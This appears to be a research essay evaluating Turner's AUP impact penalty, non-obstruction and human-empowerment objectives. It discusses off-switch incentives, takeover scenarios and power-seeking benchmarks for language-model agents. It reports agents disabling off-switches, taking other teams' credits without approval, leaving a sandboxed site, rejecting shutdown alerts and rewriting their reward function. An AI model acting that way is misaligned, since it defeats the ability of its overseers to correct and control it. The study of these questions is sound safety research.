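Some harms build up through steps that each look small to everyone. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and the best time slots for one manager. Other team members find it harder and harder to organize their own work, even if the assistant doesn't know about them or intend to get in their way.

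Each booking can earn its reward at once and leave the assistant exactly as able to make bookings as before, so the penalty is zero. If the bookings remove 1% of its teammates' remaining options every working day, the teammates have about 8% of their options left after 250 working days, but the total penalty is still zero.

Turner's formula misses the harm in the meeting rooms example because other people suffer the loss. The small size of the steps is not the reason, since the formula counts even small gains in the agent's *own* ability.

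Delay causes a further problem, because comparing an action with one step of inaction rarely shows the full difference between them. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch, and survival is the only auxiliary goal. Disabling the switch at the first step has a penalty of 1 before scaling, although staying on is worth 250 at the discount factor in their experiments. Projecting the results of acting and not acting further ahead corrects this, but a longer projection of the assistant's ability to book rooms still doesn't include anything about the team.

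Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, worried more generally about slow change. He thought the default bad outcome was a world in which increasingly powerful AI makes everything faster and more complicated, and people gradually lose their grip on what is going on. He asked what "low impact" would mean for an AI whose job is to help people cope with such a world, and in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more objective impact than the intended ones. He thought low impact could be the right aim if everyone had the technology to transform the world quickly but had agreed not to use it, so that the remaining danger was transforming it by accident. He considered this situation quite unlikely.

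Turner's conjecture concerns a single capable AI, so it doesn't cover this kind of risk. That is a reasonable limit on a conjecture, but it also limits the protection the penalty can offer. The off switch is a weak safeguard here too, because people have no strong reason to use it on any particular day, and by the time they notice the problem, they may depend on the system for most of what they do.

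### Should losses of power count?

Several of these harms would also reduce the agent's own power. An agent that blows up the Earth, for example, loses its own workshop. A commenter on Turner's sequence was about to object that the conceptual penalty ignores such cases, but then noticed that it applies to losses of power as well as gains, so the agent wouldn't blow up the Earth. However, he saw that the penalty would also give the agent a reason to resist being switched off, since that is a large loss of power.

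Turner answered that resistance is much less of a problem if the penalty counts only increases, measured against inaction. But this also removes the penalty for pressing the button. The example here is a workshop that can make 10 clips a day and can't expand, with a position worth 100. The button destroys the Earth and yields 500 clips the same day. The table shows the penalty for four actions under three versions of the formula, all using the inaction baseline and Turner's final divisor.

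| Action | Changes in both directions | Increases only | Decreases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | $10\lambda$ | 0 | $10\lambda$ |
| Disable the off switch before tonight's shutdown | $1.11\lambda$ | $1.11\lambda$ | 0 |
| Work as usual and let tonight's shutdown happen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report a fault, after which the designers shut the agent down | $10\lambda$ | 0 | $10\lambda$ |

If the penalty counts both increases and decreases in power, pressing the button earns $500 - 10\lambda$, which is less than the 100 from ordinary work when $\lambda$ is above 40. If it counts only increases, the agent presses the button at any $\lambda$. If it counts only decreases, the agent can disable the switch without penalty, which is why Turner and colleagues had rejected that version.

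The two-sided penalty does better in the third row than the commenter feared. If shutdown is coming anyway, doing nothing also leads to it, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. The problem is in the fourth row, where the agent's own action leads to shutdown. An agent that admits a fault causes itself a large loss of power, and the two-sided penalty punishes this as heavily as destroying the planet. Turner and colleagues wanted an agent that accepts shutdown without having an incentive to shut itself down. The two-sided penalty roughly achieves that, but it also gives the agent a strong reason to keep quiet about its faults.

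Counting only increases in power removes the penalty for honesty, but the task reward still favours silence, since an agent that is off makes no clips. So the one-sided version loses the protection against the button and removes only part of the incentive to stay silent.

Designers could try to deal with shutdown separately. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to construct goals that let a system accept changes to them. The method replaces the usual training signal with one based on how well each action would have served the original goal if the system had rejected any update. A system trained this way gains nothing by preventing an update, since its score already assumes that it rejected the update. In simple navigation puzzles and with language models that write code, such systems accepted shutdown and new goals, and still performed well when no update came.

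In principle, designers could calculate a two-sided penalty in the same way, as though the agent had refused to be switched off. Shutdown would then no longer count as a loss of power, but destroying the Earth still would. This would help only with harms that also damage the agent. The penalty would still be zero for the escaped virus in an automated lab, the vase and the meeting rooms.

### Auxiliary goals

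Turner's final formula would penalize some of these harms if it still included the auxiliary goals he dropped. Turner and colleagues reason that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and that spilling paint interferes with the many goals that require a clean floor. If the auxiliary goals include some of these, the agent becomes less able to achieve them, and the penalty rises. The penalty would also rise for the virus, since an agent that can't bring people back to life becomes less able to achieve any goal that requires living people.

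This requires more information than the primary-goal penalty. The agent's description of the world must distinguish a whole vase from a broken one, and some of the goals must depend on the difference. In a small grid world, random goals over all the states do this automatically. In a house or a city, random goals might mostly concern details nobody cares about, so designers would have to know roughly which parts of the world matter to people, though not what people want done with them.

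Auxiliary goals still measure what the *agent* can do. If a robot locks its owner out of a room and keeps the key, the robot can still use everything inside. Yang and colleagues make a similar criticism of both AUP and relative reachability. Neither measure would detect that a particular person had lost all say in whether a state of the world comes about, as long as that state remained reachable.

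### Non-obstruction

In late 2020, Turner described a standard based directly on what people can do. He called an AI non-obstructive for a set of goals $S$ if switching it on leaves a person no worse off for any goal in the set:

$$V_P^{\,\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on}) \;\ge\; V_P^{\,\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } P \text{ in } S$$

Here $\text{pol}(P)$ is how the person would behave if their goal were $P$, and $V$ is how well things would then go by the standard of $P$. The comparison covers some reasonable period, such as a year.

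Turner illustrates this with a small game. With the AI off, a person chooses between donuts and dogs. With the AI on, it chooses instead, and it can also pick pancakes, which the person can't get alone. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes. An AI that always picks pancakes leaves the person worse off under the four rankings that don't put pancakes first. An AI that always picks donuts leaves the person worse off under the three rankings that put dogs above donuts. The AI can avoid obstructing anyone only if its choice depends on what the person wants, and the simplest way to arrange that is to let the person decide.

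Under non-obstruction, all the harms in this section would count. A pandemic makes people worse off for nearly every goal, and the crowded-out team is worse off than it would be without the scheduling assistant. Non-obstruction also covers manipulation. If someone asks an AI to help them choose shoes and would end up with the blue pair whatever they liked at the start, the AI has obstructed most of the preferences they might have had.

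However, the standard requires a lot of knowledge about people. Someone has to choose the set $S$ and leave out silly goals, such as the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI. More importantly, $\text{pol}$ requires predicting how a person would act for each goal they might have, including how badly they would plan. One commenter thought that much of the difficulty in the definition lies in specifying this function. Turner acknowledged that nobody can work out $\text{pol}$, and said he meant non-obstruction as a tool for thinking about AI designs, not a method for building one.

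Comparing an AI's effects with what would happen if it were off can also mislead. If another AI is about to kill everyone, an AI that kills them first counts as non-obstructive, since they would have died with it off too. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally analyse non-obstruction and a variant of corrigibility they call shutdown instructability. They prove that shutdown instructability implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, continued human autonomy and no harm to the user.

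### Measuring human power

More recent work tries to measure people's power in ways a machine could calculate. Much of it starts from empowerment, a quantity from information theory that measures how strongly an agent's actions determine what happens next. A person's empowerment is high when their choices lead to many different futures, and zero when everything they do leads to the same one. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses empowerment as a training objective for language-model assistants, in place of data on people's preferences. The assistant does the obvious, general parts of a task.

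Yang and colleagues used empowerment to look for harm to bystanders. They generated 400 small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes out of the way. They trained assistants to help the user either by increasing the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal and acting on it. Then they compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would be if the assistant acted at random. The table shows how often the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a random one would.

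| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The harm depends on the assistant's objective as well as its abilities. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant freezes the bystander because it treats their movements as interference. In another layout, the assistant leaves a bystander trapped in a corner, since freeing them never helps the user. This counts as disempowerment only because the comparison is with a random assistant, which would sometimes move the box by luck. The bystander is no worse off than they would be with an assistant that does nothing.

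In 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, training the assistant to empower both people raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a crowd, and someone has to decide how much weight each person gets. The people in these experiments were simple planning programs, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants would have these effects.

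Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and make human power the AI's whole objective. In a revised version, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the formula from a list of axioms. They define a person's power in a state $s$ as

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^2,$$

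where $C_g(s)$ is the person's discounted chance of achieving goal $g$, given how people really behave. (The exponent can be any number above 1, but they argue that 2 is a natural choice.) Someone who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has 3 bits of power. If an AI locks away half of the outcomes, 2 bits remain. Someone who can choose among four outcomes but has only an even chance of getting each one has 0 bits, since $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$.

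The formula for a whole population gives most weight to the people with the least power:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

With $\xi = 1$, two people who each have 1 bit of power give a total of 0. If one of them loses that bit, the total falls below 0 however much power the other gains. The AI adds up this total over time, so both slow and sudden losses count.

Their AI doesn't know or guess what anyone wants. It does need a model of how people would act for each goal they might have, which is the same function that Turner thought nobody could work out. The 2025 version adds estimates of how rationally each person acts, what they expect others to do, and which habits and social norms they follow. The AI also has to know who counts as a person. In the formula above, removing someone from the list raises the total, so if a designer dropped the dead from the list, the formula would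 score a pandemic as an improvement.

Shutdown is a problem for this objective too. Heitzig and Potham show that in a simple model, the robot usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive them of its help. The robot might also deceive people about one another's behaviour when false beliefs would leave them better able to achieve their goals. And it could inadvertently gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for example by doing research that only it can understand. The primary-goal penalty was meant to prevent that kind of gain.

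A designer could instead give the AI an ordinary task and require only that human power never fall below its starting level. Heitzig and Potham mention this option, which is closer to an impact measure, but warn that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy. They also worry that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour. If the model overestimates what people would do with an opportunity, the AI will believe they have power that they can't use in practice.

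## What do tests and later work show about the proposal?

Turner tested the primary-goal penalty on a single level of a toy game, called Correction. The level has about 19 states and comes from the gridworlds that Turner and colleagues had built for the older version of AUP. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, but the level ends after two time steps unless the agent disables an off-switch by touching it. A yellow light comes on one step before shutdown.

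An ordinary agent disables the switch and walks on to the goal. Under the one-step-ahead version of the older AUP penalty, the agent does the same when $\lambda$ is 1 or less. Under Turner's final formula, it does so only when $\lambda$ is 0.125 or less. The lower threshold is better because the agent accepts shutdown at more of the settings designers might choose.

The two thresholds have different causes. The older penalty uses a one-step comparison, so the switch hardly affects it. It mostly penalizes reaching the goal, because that ends the level and the agent can then no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. The agent gets about $1 - \lambda$ for finishing, so it stops trying when $\lambda$ is above 1. The final formula penalizes the steps that lead to the goal, but not reaching it.

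A rough calculation explains the figure of 0.125. Under the final formula, each unrewarded step of the best plan has a penalty of $\lambda/\gamma$, which is almost exactly $\lambda$ at the discount factor of 0.996 used in the earlier gridworld experiments. If the agent needs about eight such steps to earn its one point of reward, the total penalty equals the reward when $\lambda$ is about 1/8. Disabling the switch has the same penalty as any other step. An agent with an equally long walk and no off-switch would therefore give up at about the same $\lambda$, so the result may show only that the formula discourages walking.

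Correction also can't test whether an agent can still do useful work under the penalty. The agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best possible outcome is that it shuts down with its task undone, and an agent that never moves gets full marks. Turner himself left open whether the formula would lead to the mild plans he wanted in a richer environment.

The older penalty can pass this level too. When Turner and colleagues had it project the effects of each action nine steps ahead, with $\lambda = 0.67$, the agent left the switch alone and completed the other four levels without side effects. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes a similar off-switch test. Agents disabled the switch when they lost points only for becoming less able, but not when they also lost points for becoming more able.

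### Results with auxiliary goals

The better-known evidence for AUP comes from agents with auxiliary goals. In the five gridworlds, randomly generated goals were enough to stop an agent from wedging a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a single auxiliary goal in SafeLife, which has billions of states. They obtained this goal by training a neural network to compress the agent's view of the grid into one number.

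In the SafeLife task where new cells appear at random, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent trained without a penalty, and did 39% as much damage to the green patterns. In a task where the agent removes red cells, AUP prevented only a quarter of the damage. The experimenters also varied the strength of the penalty in one of the easier tasks:

| Final $\lambda$ | Task reward | Damage score |
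|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty has a useful middle range. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent does about half the damage and still completes nearly all of the task, and it stops moving only under a much stricter penalty. Nobody seems to have published such a table for the primary-goal penalty, and these results give little reason to expect similar ones. The SafeLife agent could earn reward without much changing its ability to achieve an unrelated auxiliary goal. If the task and the penalty use the same reward function, though, most preparation for the task raises the penalty. The final formula also ignores losses of ability, and penalizing those losses is what protected the green patterns.

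The method was sensitive to the number of auxiliary goals. When the experimenters used four instead of one, reward fell from 30.9 to 9.6 and damage rose from 2.19 to 3.77. With eight, the agent earned almost no reward. This surprised them, because more goals had helped in the gridworlds. Turner told AXRP that when he wrote the gridworld paper, he had no formal explanation for why random goals worked, and that this was why he began proving theorems about power.

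Krakovna complained that readers could easily take these results as support for the new penalty, as she herself had two months earlier. Turner had introduced the penalty in a post about "scaling" AUP to superhuman agents, which suggested that it was the same method applied in a harder setting. The abstract of Turner's 2022 thesis mentions experiments only in gridworlds and in environments based on the Game of Life.

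### The tests that critics wanted

Turner often asked himself what design would lead a superintelligent agent to put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world. Krakovna suggested turning this into a test environment where the agent can put the strawberry on the plate modestly, do it while taking over, or do nothing. She wanted to see the agent choose the modest plan, rather than switch from taking over to doing nothing as $\lambda$ rises.

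The outcome would depend a lot on the layout. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.99, and that the agent earns 1 point if it gets the strawberry onto the plate. It needs one step to fetch the strawberry and can place it at the next, but there is a 10% chance that somebody spoils its only attempt. If it spends two more steps taking over, nobody can interfere. Under Turner's final formula, the plans earn:

- modest plan: $0.891 - 1.01\lambda$
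- takeover: $0.970 - 3.00\lambda$

The agent chooses the modest plan when $\lambda$ is between about 0.04 and 0.88, so it passes the test. But it rejects takeover only because takeover needs two more unrewarded steps. If the agent could remove the same 10% risk by using those steps to wash the plate and shut the window, the formula would give the same penalty.

Now suppose that the agent can take over in the same step in which it places the strawberry:

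- modest plan: $0.891 - 1.01\lambda$
- takeover: $0.990 - 1.01\lambda$

No value of $\lambda$ now makes the modest plan best. The agent takes over when $\lambda$ is below 0.98 and idles when it is above, as Krakovna feared. A designer who tests only one layout could get either result by choosing that layout, so a convincing experiment would have to vary how quickly the agent can take over.

The other test would check whether an agent that can build subagents uses Armstrong's trick of handing the work to one. Turner thought programming such a gridworld would be a good project for someone new to AI safety, and Krakovna believed Armstrong was already working on it. Nobody seems to have published results from either test for the primary-goal penalty.

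### How confident Turner was

When Turner finished *Reframing Impact* in 2020, after about 700 hours of work, he attached probabilities to its main claims:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| The theory of attainable utility describes how people feel impacted | 95% |
| The conceptual penalty prevents catastrophe, if the catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 85% |
| The conjecture is true | 70% |
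| For superhuman agents, it is better to penalize gains in ability on the agent's own goal than on other goals | 65% |
| A simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists | 25% |

Multiplying the 85% by the 70% gives a probability of about 60% that the conjecture is true and the conceptual penalty prevents catastrophe. Turner gave only 25% to a simple formula, so he seems to have had much more confidence in the idea than in anyone's chances of formulating it simply. The 65% is only for a comparison, and a penalty can be better than its rivals without being good enough. Turner later preferred a penalty on average gains across many goals, which suggests that he would no longer give this claim the same figure.

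### If reward isn't the goal

Turner's proposal treats the reward function as the agent's goal. His 2020 posts on AUP now open with a warning that this is a misconception. He explained why in 2022. His argument concerns a common family of training methods in which a system takes an action and the reward determines how strongly training reinforces whatever led to it.

He imagines people training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the parts of its network that recognize rubbish and reach for it. The robot won't necessarily care about the button. Even if it learns what the button does, it might not try to press it, because training has reinforced thoughts about rubbish and not thoughts about reward.

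Most agents in the gridworld experiments were planners with a perfect model of the level. They calculated the penalized reward of each plan and chose the best, so the penalized reward was their goal. But with a trained network, the penalty only makes training reinforce some actions less, or discourage them.

Suppose designers train a network in the paperclip workshop from earlier and penalize it whenever it builds the factory. It might learn to avoid gaining power, or it might only learn not to build factories. It would earn the same reward in training either way, but a network that had only learned not to build factories might still buy a rival's workshop. Turner's proof that attainable utility for $R$ limits attainable penalized reward doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the best possible score, which the network may not have learned to pursue.

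The warning also weakens some objections. An agent is most likely to find Armstrong's trick if it searches through plans for the highest penalized reward. Training can reinforce the trick only if the network tries it. But the penalty can still discourage useful work. If the penalty for fetching wire outweighs the reward for the clips, training will on balance discourage the agent from fetching wire.

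Training also complicates Turner's advice to start with a very strict penalty and relax it slowly. A planner uses only the current $\lambda$, but a network retains behavior it learned under earlier values. If it has learned to stand still, it may not discover useful work when the penalty is relaxed. The SafeLife experimenters did the reverse, raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1 during training, and noted that an AUP agent can still make serious mistakes while it is learning.

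*When is reward ever the optimization target* cites a reply by the writer gwern, who disputed Turner's view of reward and argued that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner had limited his argument to certain training methods, and he has since partly changed his mind about language models. These models are trained on text that discusses reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could reinforce thoughts about it. He still doubts that they will come to pursue reward for its own sake, citing an experiment by the AI company Anthropic that gradually nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

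### Measuring gains in ability

Designers can't train against gains in power unless they can detect them. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, do this without specifying any goals. They estimate an agent's empowerment from records of its behaviour. In one experiment, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in as the administrator of a shopping site. The average score was 0.268 bits when it typed valid details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. (Real empowerment can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation.)

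This shows that a program can detect a gain in access without instructions to look for it. But the agent had to log in to do its job, so a penalty on the gain would also have discouraged the work, as with fetching wire.

The estimate can also mislead. In a test on a copy of the website Reddit, one model left the copy for real websites in 40% of its runs, which raised its empowerment score even though it was failing its tasks. In a customer-service test, weaker models got higher scores than stronger ones because they called tools that didn't exist and received a wide variety of error messages.

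A more basic limitation is that Song and colleagues measure only the influence an agent uses. In Turner's example, an agent takes over the planet but still makes only 10 paperclips a day. Once the takeover was complete, the agent's unused capacity would hardly affect the score, even though the conceptual penalty is supposed to prevent the agent from gaining that capacity.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) compare what an agent acquires with the minimum it needs for its task. This is close to the instruction Turner gave in his factory example, since it allows ordinary preparation. They gave seven language models a total of 2,800 system-administration tasks on a Linux computer. One of the seven, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged all the results. It flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them. After this correction, the models' rates of power-seeking ranged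 from 0% to 5.6%. When the experimenters explicitly told a model to seek power, the judge flagged every run.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate and often started later tasks on its list without being asked. Azarm and colleagues think some of this was confusion rather than strategy. They tuned the judge to ignore some unnecessary uses of administrator privileges and checked only a sample of the tasks it passed as harmless.

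The measured rate of power-seeking depends even more on what is counted. During the runs, the experimenters sent a security alert with the correct code, telling the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, mostly because it treated them as attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues recorded this separately as resistance to changes of goal. Counting it as power-seeking would have raised the rate from one or two percent to a much higher figure.

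*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) mostly checks the state of the computer afterwards instead of relying on a judge. Each of its seven tasks has an official route and a shortcut. For example, an agent whose cloud budget is running out can ask for an extension or take credits from another team without approval. Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

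The effect of blocking the official route fits Turner's premise that agents gain power because it helps with their task. But the primary-goal penalty would not reliably favour the official route, because getting an extension and taking another team's credits both leave the agent better able to keep its service running. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues can tell the two apart because they wrote down in advance which route was official.

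### Penalties in training

Training can reduce harmful behaviour when a program can check for it. *RLVP* (2026) describes language-model agents trained with a reward for finishing the task and a separate penalty for breaking rules, such as changing something without reading it first or repeating a request that was just refused. On simple administration and customer-service tasks, the agents kept a high success rate and almost never broke the rules. On a harder benchmark, which the small model rarely solved with or without the penalty, harmful actions fell to about a sixth.

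These rules concern particular actions, so a program can check them from a record of what the agent did. To apply Turner's formula, the program would also have to estimate how well the agent *could* have done after acting and after idling. In a real office or on the open internet, the errors in that estimate might be much larger than the gains it is supposed to detect.

Later theory has given AUP a smaller role. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi combines five objectives: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off-switch, telling the truth, keeping impact low, and earning a limited task reward. The objectives are ranked, and their weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. A version of AUP supplies only the low-impact objective. Preserving access to the off-switch is a separate objective, whereas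 Turner had hoped that limiting the agent's ability would protect the switch.
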